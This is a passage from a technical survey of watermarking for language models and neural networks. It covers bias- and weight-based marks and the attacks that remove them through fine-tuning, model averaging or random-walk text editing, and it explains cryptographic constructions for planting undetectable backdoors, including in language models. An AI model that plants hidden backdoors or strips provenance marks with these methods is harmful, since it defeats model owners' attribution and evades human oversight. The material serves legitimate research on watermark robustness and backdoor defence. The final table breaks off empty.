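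The distance limit exists because very large biases could give a large inner product by accident. It appears too loose to guarantee the negligible false positive rate that the paper claims. With ε and τ both 0.5, an unrelated set of biases close to the limit would pass about 2% of the time, however large the vocabulary. The proof treats the length of Δ as growing like n, but it grows like √n. The loose limit should rarely matter in practice. If another model's 50,000 biases each differed from the original by about 1, the model would pass only if the inner product happened to be 56 standard deviations from its mean.

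### Why a blind move makes little progress

Let w be the list of original biases, so the marked biases are w + Δ. If the attacker changes them by u, the detector's inner product becomes

(Δ + u)·Δ = Δ·Δ + u·Δ.

The first term is about ε²n, so the attacker can bring the total below τε²n only if u·Δ is less than −(1 − τ)ε²n.

The detector's boundary is a flat surface between the marked and original biases, perpendicular to the line joining them. An attacker who knew w would move straight towards this surface and cross it after a distance of (1 − τ)ε√n, which is about 112ε for 50,000 tokens and τ = ½.

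Under Christ and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, the original biases could lie in any direction from the marked ones, with standard deviation ε in each, so the attacker doesn't know which way to move. For any move u the attacker chooses, u·Δ is then a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the length of u. To cross the boundary, u·Δ must land at least (1 − τ)εn/‖u‖ standard deviations from its mean. That is 223 standard deviations for a move of length 112ε, and still 10 for a move of length 2,500ε, which has a chance of less than one in 10²³.

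Embedding the mark moves the biases by about ε√n. Christ and colleagues conclude that removing it requires moving them by on the order of εn/√log n. For a vocabulary of n = 50,000, √n is about 224 and n/√log n is about 15,200 (with natural logarithms), so removing the mark requires a change about 68 times as large as embedding it does, ignoring constants.

The constants matter at this size. With τ = ½, a blind move of 15,200ε needs only a 1.6-standard-deviation coincidence, so it succeeds about 5% of the time. As n grows, the chance of success at this length falls only as an inverse power of n, too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the guarantee strictly requires a slightly shorter move. The move of 2,500ε is practically certain to fail and is about 11 times the size of the embedding change.

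The last step of the proof shows that the cleaned model has low quality, which the theorem measures by the distance between the attacker's biases and w. The marked biases are only about 224ε from w, so an attacker who moves thousands of ε away from them must also end up far from w.

### Reading the mark from text

An owner will often have only a suspect text. The text detector adds up the Δᵢ of the tokens that appear in it. It counts each distinct token once, because otherwise any text that kept repeating one favoured word would get a high score.

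In text written without the key, positive and negative values tend to cancel, but the marked model picks tokens with positive values more often. If many tokens were about equally likely before marking, the chosen token's Δᵢ averages ε². A text with k distinct tokens then scores about kε², while the score of an unmarked text varies around zero with standard deviation ε√k. The marked text's score is therefore about ε√k standard deviations above zero, which is 5 for a hundred distinct tokens and ε = 0.5, and less if the text is predictable.

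Christ and colleagues prove that the mark in the text also survives, but this theorem needs more assumptions. The text must have enough distinct tokens, and a fixed share of them must come from positions where the model had many comparable choices. The attacked model's probabilities must stay fairly close to the original's at those positions. The theorem also assumes that the attacker changes only the output biases.

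The guarantee is weak for short texts. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a marked text by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3, T has to reach about 125 before the bound is useful, and most texts in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether the detector works on a paragraph.

### Tests on OPT

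The experiments used two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, to generate stories, essays and computer code of up to 300 tokens. On OPT-1.3B, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, the detector found the mark in at least 80% of texts when ε was 0.5 or more. A simpler detector, which only counted tokens with a positive Δᵢ, found it in far fewer texts. A third language model, Mistral-7B Instruct, scored the texts out of 100, and unmarked texts averaged about 60.

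Christ and colleagues tried to remove the mark from OPT-6.7B by adding more Gaussian noise to the marked model's biases. When the attacker's noise was as strong as the owner's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the quality score fell to zero, but the detector still found the mark at least half the time. With noise five times as strong, quality was close to zero for ε of 0.6 or more, and detection mostly failed.

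The attacker's noise is independent of Δ, so on average the model favours the marked tokens as much as before. The noise hides the mark mainly by making the model repeat itself, which leaves few distinct tokens for the detector to add up. The reported detection rates cover only texts with at least 20 distinct tokens, so they exclude many of the most repetitive texts.

These results support the theorem for the attacker it describes, who does not know in which direction to change the weights. Christ and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or an attacker with a related model.

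### What a better-informed attacker can do

Suppose the attacker has an unmarked relative of the model, such as an earlier release, whose biases differ from the original biases w by Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The attacker's best estimate of w is a weighted average of the two models' biases, with weight s²/(s² + ε²) on the marked model. The average keeps that same fraction of the mark, which is half if s equals ε and a tenth if s is a third of ε. The average is also closer to w than the marked biases are, so the attack improves the model by the theorem's measure.

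Ordinary text can give a similar hint because the scheme favours the same tokens in every context. An attacker can compare how often the marked model uses each word with how often other writers or models do. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) liken the scheme to watermarks with a fixed list of favoured tokens, which other researchers have reverse-engineered.

A watermark in the output biases is easiest to remove when the original model had none, because the attacker knows that the original values were all zero. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, point out that the Hugging Face software defines LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models without output biases. To mark one of these models, the owner has to add biases, which an attacker can delete to recover the original model exactly, without any training.

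Distance is an imperfect measure of quality here, as it was for rescaled networks. If an attacker adds 100 to every bias, each token's weight is multiplied by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But with 50,000 tokens, this shift moves the biases a distance of about 22,000, which is enough to fail the detector's distance check when ε is 0.5. The owner can fix this by subtracting the average bias before testing. The shift doesn't affect the text detector.

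Attackers can also change weights other than the biases. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the mark this way could use the cleaned model to learn how to remove it by changing only the biases, an attack the theorem covers. They leave a formal version of this argument to future work. The argument isn't fully convincing, because other layers can adjust a token's probability differently in each context, and a fixed bias can't imitate that.

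### Marks that need no output biases

*GaussMark* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the model's existing weight matrices, so there is no extra part to delete. To test a text, the owner calculates how a small change to each of those weights would affect the text's log-probability under the original model, then measures how closely this gradient aligns with the secret noise. For text written without the key, the normalised alignment score follows a standard normal distribution, so the owner can set the false positive rate exactly.

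*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthens this mark by training the model further, rewarding a high detector score and penalizing poor text. On news text from Llama-2-7B, this raised detection from 71% to 98% at a false positive rate of 1%. The method still controls false positives exactly, but no theorem limits removal of the mark.

OpenStamp changes the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. Bakshi and colleagues prepare 254 lists, each containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and alter the matrix so that the meaning of the preceding text determines which lists' tokens get a higher score. Because the favoured tokens vary with context, they are harder to work out than a fixed set. Paraphrasing tends to preserve the meaning of the text, so the same lists tend to be favoured.

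The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and original models. This comparison is powerful and also improves detection of Christ and colleagues' mark. But typical scores differ between sources of unmarked text, so Bakshi and colleagues set the threshold from samples and have no formal bound on false positives. The original matrix must also stay private, since subtracting it from the marked one would reveal the whole mark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

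Xue and colleagues introduce OpenMark, a method that trains the mark into the whole model, along with a testing platform called OpenMarkX. Earlier researchers had trained models to imitate a fixed watermarking rule, but the models learned it only partly. OpenMark trains the language model together with a small network that chooses which tokens to favour after each run of ten words, so the rule adapts to what the model can learn. The owner keeps the small network as the detector. A second part of the training makes the mark less sensitive to the weight changes that would erase it fastest.

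The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Bakshi and colleagues tested the first two marks under the same conditions, but the other rows come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| Mark | Before attack | After fine-tuning | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues' biases, on Llama-2-7B | 99% | 97% on news, 71% on answers to instructions | 72% |
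| OpenStamp, on Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% on news, 70% on answers to instructions | 91% |
| MarkTune, on Llama-2-7B | 98% | Fades, but much remains after 1,500 steps | 84% after light rewriting, 27% after heavy rewriting |
| OpenMark, on LLaMA3-8B | 92% | 43% after 300 steps on mathematics, 17% after 1,500 | 32% after one round, 17% after three |

The high fine-tuning figures in the first two rows may overstate how durable the marks are, because Bakshi and colleagues updated only the inner layers when they trained the models to follow instructions, and both marks are in the output layer. In another test they also trained the output matrix, using about 60 million tokens of web text. Every mark faded, though OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect. An attacker can choose which layers to train, so the second test is a better guide to how well the marks would survive an attack.

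Bakshi and colleagues also erased OpenStamp's output matrix and retrained it from scratch. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text looks to another model, was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. This crude attack therefore takes a lot of training, but removing the mark may take less, because an attacker can start from the marked matrix and adjust it.

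### Fine-tuning is not a blind move

In a measurement that bears directly on the Gaussian assumption, Xue and colleagues compared the direction in which fine-tuning on mathematics moved OpenMark's weights with the direction in which a small change would erase the mark fastest. Most of the movement was unrelated to the mark. But after 300 steps it lined up with the erasing direction about 440 times as closely as a random move would, and after 1,500 steps about 160 times as closely.

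A likely reason is that the training text was written without the key, so training on it pulls the favoured tokens back towards their natural frequencies. In another experiment, fine-tuning on marked text preserved the mark, while fine-tuning on ordinary text erased it. An attacker who fine-tunes on ordinary text therefore gets information about the unmarked side of the boundary without seeing the original model. These measurements concern OpenMark's weights, not Christ and colleagues' biases, but ordinary text would carry the same kind of information about the biases.

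The attacker doesn't have to give up fluency either. Marking LLaMA3-8B with OpenMark raised its perplexity from 3.6 to 4.2. Fine-tuning on mathematics for 1,500 steps brought perplexity back to 3.6 and cut detection from 92% to 17%. Xue and colleagues retrained the detector on the altered model to check whether the mark survived in a form that the old detector missed. Detection rose only to 29%, so most of the signal was gone.

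They also averaged the marked weights equally with those of the unmarked original, which reduced detection to 28%. Someone who has the original doesn't need to do this, but the test suggests how much merging with a closely related model might reduce detection.

OpenMark has a narrow robustness theorem. It bounds how much closer a small change to the weights can bring the model to one trained to avoid the favoured tokens, assuming that OpenMark's training has already made the model less sensitive to such changes. The theorem doesn't bound the detection rate, whereas a certified radius like that of Bansal and colleagues guarantees that the detector still works within a stated distance. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited changes.

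An owner can make the mark last longer by using more text to train it into the model, but this somewhat lowers the model's quality. When Xue and colleagues used 160 million tokens instead of 64 million, the detection rate after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning rose from 37% to 72%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The perplexity of the marked model also rose, from 4.2 to 5.3.

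## Undetectable backdoors as candidate watermarks

Fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens a mark like OpenMark because the mark changes how the model writes ordinary text. An owner might do better with a mark that changes nothing a thief will see. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build one, although it presented the method as a threat. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a key alter a few details of an application so that the model approves it. The bank can't discover the backdoor by testing the model.

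A model's owner could use an undetectable backdoor as a watermark. Adi and colleagues' trigger set is already a backdoor with 100 fixed triggers. In the newer constructions, the owner can use a key to turn almost any input into a trigger, and the backdoor's secrecy follows from cryptographic assumptions. But the proofs mostly concern secrecy, which is a different property from unremovability.

### Two kinds of secrecy

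A backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability also covers those that have all its weights.

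Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a further property, non-replicability, which means that seeing triggers made with the key does not help people make new ones. An owner who has to prove ownership more than once needs this property as well as secrecy.

### A signature check inside the model

One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

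The owner splits each input into three parts: the main content w, a bit y, and n bits for a signature. If the last part is a valid signature of w and y, the marked model gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise it runs the original network. To make a trigger, the owner chooses y, signs w and y, and writes the signature into the input, which changes at most n + 1 bits.

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the marked model is as accurate as the original. Anyone who finds an input on which the two models differ has forged a signature. This holds even for someone with the weights, because the network contains only the verification key. The construction works for any model, but it is undetectable only to someone with black-box access, since someone with the weights may notice the part that checks signatures.

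Such a backdoor could provide convincing proof of ownership. The owner registers the verification key in advance. In a dispute, a judge picks ordinary inputs and random answers, the owner signs them, and the judge checks whether the suspect model gives those answers. An unmarked yes-or-no classifier would pass 20 such tests by chance about once in a million tries. Seeing the signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign new ones, whereas anyone who sees Adi and colleagues' trigger images can retrain the model on them.

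The judge has to check the signatures as well as the answers, because ordinary networks have adversarial examples and a false claimant with no key could often find small changes to inputs that alter the answers. A thief could also add a second signature check to the stolen model and claim to be its owner. The registration date would help settle that dispute, as would showing that the owner's original doesn't respond to the thief's signatures.

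Resistance to removal is much weaker. A thief who has the weights and finds the signature check can disconnect it. A thief with the verification key can also screen queries for valid signatures and answer them with the original network. Even a thief who finds nothing can randomly flip a few of the less important bits in every input. If a signature takes up 2,048 bits and the thief flips each with a probability of 1%, the signature survives in about one in a billion signed inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor tolerate some noise, so the thief might have to flip more bits.

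*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature construction to image classifiers and uses it for watermarking, authentication and tracking who uses a model. Its proofs cover undetectability, forgery and persistence, provided attackers don't have the secret key. The paper lists the strict need for black-box access as a drawback. The scheme therefore suits a model that customers can only query, and offers much less protection once someone has stolen the weights.

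### A mark in the random numbers

Another construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is undetectable even to someone who has every weight, but it applies to a special kind of network, one with a single hidden layer of random Fourier features. Node i computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) for an input x, where gᵢ is a list of random Gaussian numbers and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the last layer, which forms a weighted sum of the cosines. The network's answer is the sign of that sum.

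To plant the mark, the owner picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a node at cos 36° = 0.81 moves to cos 216° = −0.81. The weighted sum and the answer also change sign, unless the sum was very close to zero.

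A tester would have to distinguish these lists from ordinary Gaussian ones. The marked lists lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, called "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious to anyone who knows s, but finding them without s would solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. The owner can use the agreed data and training algorithm, because only the random numbers differ. A similar construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes and relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

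This mark is a poor proof of ownership because it is replicable. Anyone who sees an input before and after the owner activates the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get s. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, the theorem allows an s with 100 non-zero entries and a length of 20. A thief who knows this s can spoil the alignment by moving each gᵢ, which has a length of about 100, by at most 0.025 along s. The owner could therefore lose the mark after one public demonstration.

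A thief who doesn't know s can draw a new hidden layer and train a new last layer on the marked model's answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the construction in working code, but the guarantee still depends on the same unproven assumption about lattices.

### Persistence under further training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an owner can make any network immune to gradient descent, the usual training method. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the effect is zero for every weight, no weight changes.

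The owner combines three copies of the network with a node that takes their majority vote, which makes the network about three times as large. Changing one weight in one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the voting node's weights don't affect the result either. Every gradient is therefore zero, so the network stays the same no matter how long the thief trains it or on what data.

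This is much weaker than what Adi and colleagues called persistency, which covers every removal procedure that runs within a time limit. A thief will quickly notice that training has no effect, and can then extract one of the three copies and train that. Random noise can change two copies at once. The proof doesn't cover training with a penalty on the size of the weights, because the penalty has its own gradient. It also assumes that each copy outputs exactly 0 or 1, whereas a language model outputs graded probabilities.

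The signature check may persist through ordinary fine-tuning. The check always fails on ordinary inputs, and in many designs its output stays at zero when its weights change slightly, so fine-tuning leaves those weights alone. This avoids the gradual fading of marks like OpenMark, but it doesn't stop a thief who edits the network directly. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the random-features backdoor can survive gradient descent.

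### Hiding the signature check

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a signature check from people who have the weights. They assume that the developer obfuscates every model before release, for example to protect trade secrets. The developer converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. The developer can add a backdoor just before obfuscating the circuit.

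A trigger must contain both a valid signature and a secret seed. The circuit uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch the k-bit seed into 2k random-looking bits, then compares the result with a stored value. The proof replaces the stored value with a truly random string, a change no efficient algorithm can detect. There are 2²ᵏ strings of length 2k but only 2ᵏ seeds, so almost certainly no seed produces the random string. In that case, no input can activate the backdoor, and the circuit computes exactly what the honest one does. Obfuscation then makes the two circuits indistinguishable, assuming they have the same size.

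The result is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models by hiding the trigger inside a normal-looking prompt. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the obfuscators with security proofs are still far too slow for practical use. Secrecy also requires the developer to obfuscate unmarked models, because otherwise the obfuscation would reveal that a model had a mark.

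| Backdoor | Networks covered | Undetectable to someone with the weights | Triggers reveal how to make more | A way to remove or evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Not guaranteed | No | Disconnect the check |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine nodes | Yes | Yes | Learn s from one trigger, or redraw the hidden layer and retrain |
| Obfuscated signature check | Any that the developer obfuscates | Yes | No | Disturb the input bits that carry the trigger, or copy the model's answers |

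### Removing a mark without finding it

The secrecy of the key makes signature-based marks easy to escape by copying the model. A thief without the key will almost never send a valid trigger, so the copy learns only from unmarked answers. An undetectable backdoor can't prevent this by putting errors into answers to ordinary queries, the way DAWN does.

Copying the model takes about as much effort as training one, so a thief would prefer an easier method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over random variations of an input. A small change to the input then can't sharply change the averaged answer, whatever the owner has hidden in the model. The average stays accurate if the correct answers vary slowly between nearby inputs.

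The proven protection is sometimes limited to very small changes to the input. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answers vary slowly and the model's average error is 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, smoothing at most triples that error, and a change to the input with a length below about 0.0065 can move the answer by at most 0.25. The secret list s in the earlier example has a length of 20, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. An owner who expects smoothing can also make the triggers differ more from ordinary inputs.

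Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an owner can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so averaging nearby answers doesn't help. They developed methods that avoid this problem. They compare removal without detection to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

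Their strongest definition requires a cleaning method to produce practically the same distribution of clean models whichever accurate model it starts from. The marked and unmarked models are both accurate, so cleaning either one gives practically the same distribution. No detector, even one with the key and unlimited time, can then find the mark in the cleaned model noticeably more often than in a model made without the key. Such a method therefore removes every possible watermark for the tasks it covers.

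The basic idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum, and the user doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

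### Cleaning functions with a simple structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues meet their strongest definition for "Fourier-heavy" functions. Take a small decision tree whose inputs are all +1 or −1. If x₁ is +1, its answer is x₂; otherwise its answer is x₃. The same function is

½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

Every function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. The function is τ-heavy if every coefficient that isn't zero has a size of at least τ, which is ½ for this tree. A thief can clean a marked model of a heavy function in three steps:

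1. Query the marked model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the products with large coefficients without trying all 2ⁿ of them.
2. Discard the marked model.
3. Estimate the coefficient of each listed product from correctly labelled examples, and add up the terms to get a new model.

If the marked model is accurate enough, each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the true one. Products that belong on the list then have coefficients of at least 2τ/3, and all others have at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore yields the same list, which is all the thief takes from the marked model.

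For some tasks this takes less computation than learning from scratch. With n inputs, decision trees of depth log₂ n are 2/n-heavy, so cleaning takes polynomial time. The standard learning algorithm takes time of about n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these trees from random examples. But the marked model must be extremely accurate. For a yes-or-no function, its error rate can be at most (τ/12)², which with 1,000 inputs allows about three errors in 100 million. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely, which is not true of photographs or text.

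A separate method corrects answers one at a time, for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of n real numbers. To answer a query x*, the thief picks two points on a line through x* so that each point, on its own, is a uniformly random input. The model's answers at those points are probably right, even if the owner has corrupted all its answers near x*. The thief fits a straight line to the two answers, calculates its value at x*, then repeats the process and takes the median. This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function takes about n examples.

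However, small errors grow by a factor of about n, or about (nd²)ᵈ for polynomials of degree d. With 100 inputs and degree 3, the factor is roughly 700 million, ignoring constants. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only keeps each cleaned answer within a certain distance of the right one. In the basic linear method, whoever built the original model can still control where the answer falls within that range. An owner might therefore be able to leave a mark in these small deviations.

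No method of this kind can beat learning on every task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if a function has no structure, querying a model of it is hardly more useful than collecting the same number of labelled examples. This result limits only methods that rely solely on queries and must work for every function in a class, so a thief may still be able to remove a particular fragile mark.

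### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A thief who runs a stolen model can also leave the watermark in place and try to recognise the owner's test queries. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender. For a watermark, the owner is the attacker and the thief is the defender.

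The owner chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the owner makes a marked function that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The thief receives either f with an ordinary input or the marked function with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

With unlimited computing time, the thief can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The thief uses the model to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a rule from those labels and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious query. The thief repeats this with fresh inputs and rejects the query if most predictions disagree with the model's answer. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each round uses 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20%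 chance of including an altered answer. By the proof's bound, the thief then errs at most about 1.5% of the time.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient thief can use this strategy too. For decision trees whose inputs are random yes-or-no values, a much faster test only counts how many values the tree checks before it reaches an output. Suppose the trees have 1,000 endpoints and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. In the original tree, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more checks. But the counts for the original and marked trees must add up to at least 40 on the trigger, because otherwise the trees would disagree on too many other inputs. The marked tree therefore almost always needs more than 20 checks on the trigger, which lets the thief detect it.

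The opposite holds for general programs. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient thief can do noticeably better than guessing on all polynomial-size circuits. The proof alters one answer of a pseudorandom function and obfuscates the program, much as Cohen and colleagues did for their watermark. It shows that some programs can contain hidden triggers, but not that a useful trained model can, because nobody can learn the function used in the proof.

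The game also restricts the owner more than a real dispute would. Christiano and colleagues require the trigger to be random because someone who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily, but a real owner can choose it. An owner can also mark more inputs, as DAWN does by altering up to about 0.5% of answers. At that rate, the voting strategy has a useful guarantee only if the VC dimension is well below 200, which is very small for a neural network.

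### Towards realistic networks

In 2026, several papers extended undetectable backdoors to networks closer to those used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the original white-box proofs cover only a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. It uses hidden sparse patterns to mark trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also plants backdoors in trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for stronger secrecy in deep networks, so that a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power would still have almost no advantage in detecting the backdoor.

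Undetectable backdoors remain harder to build in language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an earlier construction that builds cryptographic operations into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. No efficient attacker can find a trigger for the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide that the backdoor exists. The obfuscation-based method applies to language models only in theory.

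Removal methods for language models have come from experiments. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that removes backdoors by editing the model's weights, tested on a limited set of artificial backdoors. The user must know the trigger and the rule for inserting it, so the method can't be used against a watermark whose triggers are still secret. But an owner who reveals a fixed trigger in court may give the next thief the information the method requires.

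## The random-walk argument against strong watermarks on outputs

Someone who only wants unmarked text can edit the text instead of tampering with the model that wrote it. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, editing defeats every strong watermark on outputs (one meant to resist all changes that preserve quality). The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The proof is short, and most of the dispute since has been about whether its assumptions hold for real text.

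### A judge and an editor

The attacker has a quality oracle, which scores any response to the prompt, and a perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change to a response, such as replacing a few words. The perturbation oracle can spoil the text most of the time, as long as its chance of preserving quality never drops below some fixed level.

The attack has four steps:

1. Score the marked response.
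2. Have the editor make a random change to the current version.
3. Keep the change if the new version scores at least as well as the marked response. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then use the last version.

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to find a judge easily, because checking a text is usually easier than writing one. Even the marked model can be the judge. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* that a judge only has to answer yes or no or give a number, which is too short to carry a watermark. The editor can be a much weaker model that fills in missing words, but it shouldn't be the marked model, which would keep putting favoured words back.

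Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Any change would spoil that answer, so the owner can't watermark it and an editor can't turn it into another good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore believe that an editor will usually be feasible wherever a watermark is.

### Why the key stops mattering

The attack is a random walk on a graph whose points are all the responses at least as good as the marked one. An arrow leads from one response to another if the editor can turn the first into the second in a single change, and the arrow's weight is the probability of that change.

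The theorem requires the graph to be irreducible, meaning the walk can get from any good response to any other without passing through a bad one. The graph must also be aperiodic, which rules out walks that can return to a point only at regular intervals, such as after an even number of steps. The chance of being at each response then settles to a fixed value, wherever the walk began. These values form the stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps it takes for the walk's probabilities to come within a chosen small distance of it.

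The editor and the judge work without the key, so the stationary distribution doesn't depend on it. After the mixing time, the attacker's text is practically a random good response drawn without the key. The detector can flag such a response no more often than its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the attacker evades detection about 99% of the time.

The attack's success rate is the product of four probabilities: that the marked response is good enough for the two conditions to apply, that the editor produces enough acceptable changes, that the walk has mixed, and that the detector raises no false alarm. The simplest version of the theorem requires the conditions to hold only from the median quality upwards, so its guarantee covers only about half of responses. With a false positive rate of 10%, that gives a success rate of 45%. If the conditions also hold for lower-quality responses,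 the rate approaches 90%. The attacker needs to try roughly as many changes as the mixing time divided by the share of changes that preserve quality. For example, if the walk needs 1,900 accepted changes and half of all changes pass, 4,000 attempts will be enough in more than 99.9% of cases.

The proof seems to have a gap, because the walk stays at or above the quality of the marked response, and that quality could depend on the key. In principle, an owner could pick a secret quality level for each key and have the detector look for texts at exactly that level. If better texts are rare, the walk will mostly stay near the level where it started, and the detector will still flag the result. The argument holds if quality has a limited number of grades. With ten grades, the probability that the detector flags the result of a fully mixed walk is at most ten times the false positive rate.

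A larger limitation is that the theorem doesn't say how long mixing takes. The general bound is proportional to

1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π·d)),

where g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities, π is the probability of the rarest response in the stationary distribution, and d is the chosen distance from that distribution. Nobody can compute g for real text, because the graph is far too large. If g were extremely close to 1, the theorem would still be true, but the attack might take longer than anyone could wait. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, note that the theorem leaves open how much editing an efficient watermark can withstand.

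### A text with 300 word slots

To see how fast a mark can fade, suppose a text has 300 slots, each of which can hold either of two equally good words, and the key favours one word in each pair. The marked model picks the favoured word 70% of the time, while a writer without the key would pick it 50% of the time. The marked text therefore has about 210 favoured words, compared with 150 expected by chance. The standard deviation of the chance count is 8.66, so the detection score, which is the number of standard deviations above chance, is 60/8.66, or about 6.9.

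At each step, the attacker picks a slot at random and flips a coin to choose its word. Every combination of words is equally good, so the judge accepts every change. After t steps, a given slot is untouched with probability (299/300)ᵗ, and only untouched slots are still biased towards the key. The average score is therefore 6.93 × (299/300)ᵗ.

| Steps | Slots never redrawn | Favoured words | Detection score |
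|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 210 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 215 | 193 | 4.96 |
| 200 | 154 | 181 | 3.55 |
| 430 | 71 | 164 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 152 | 0.25 |

After about 430 steps, the average score falls to 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. About half of the attacked texts would still score above the threshold, so a careful attacker would continue. Raising the threshold to reduce false accusations makes the attack easier. With a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000, the average falls below the threshold after 165 steps. Longer texts take disproportionately more steps. With 3,000 slots, the score starts at about 22 and takes roughly 7,800 steps to reach 1.645.

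Mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but it isn't necessary. In this example, the mark is gone long before the walk has mixed thoroughly. The attacker needs about 1,900 steps on average to redraw every slot at least once. The general bound on mixing time is looser still. With g = 299/300 and a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the rarest text, it comes to about 64,000 steps for a distance of 1%, ignoring its constant factor.

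Real text is less convenient for the attacker, because words depend on their neighbours and many changes do damage.

### The 2023 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on short news texts that Llama-2-7B wrote under three watermarks. KGW uses the preceding words to pick a new set of favoured tokens at each position. Unigram uses the same set throughout. EXP leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged and uses the key to determine the random choices. The editor, T5-XL, blanked out about six words at a time and filled the gap. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, then scored the result, and GPT-3.5 checked it for errors.

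The table shows average detection scores and the verdict of GPT-4, which was not used in the attack. The verdict can range from −1, if GPT-4 always strongly preferred the watermarked original, to +1, if it always strongly preferred the attacked version.

| Watermark | Score before | Score after | GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
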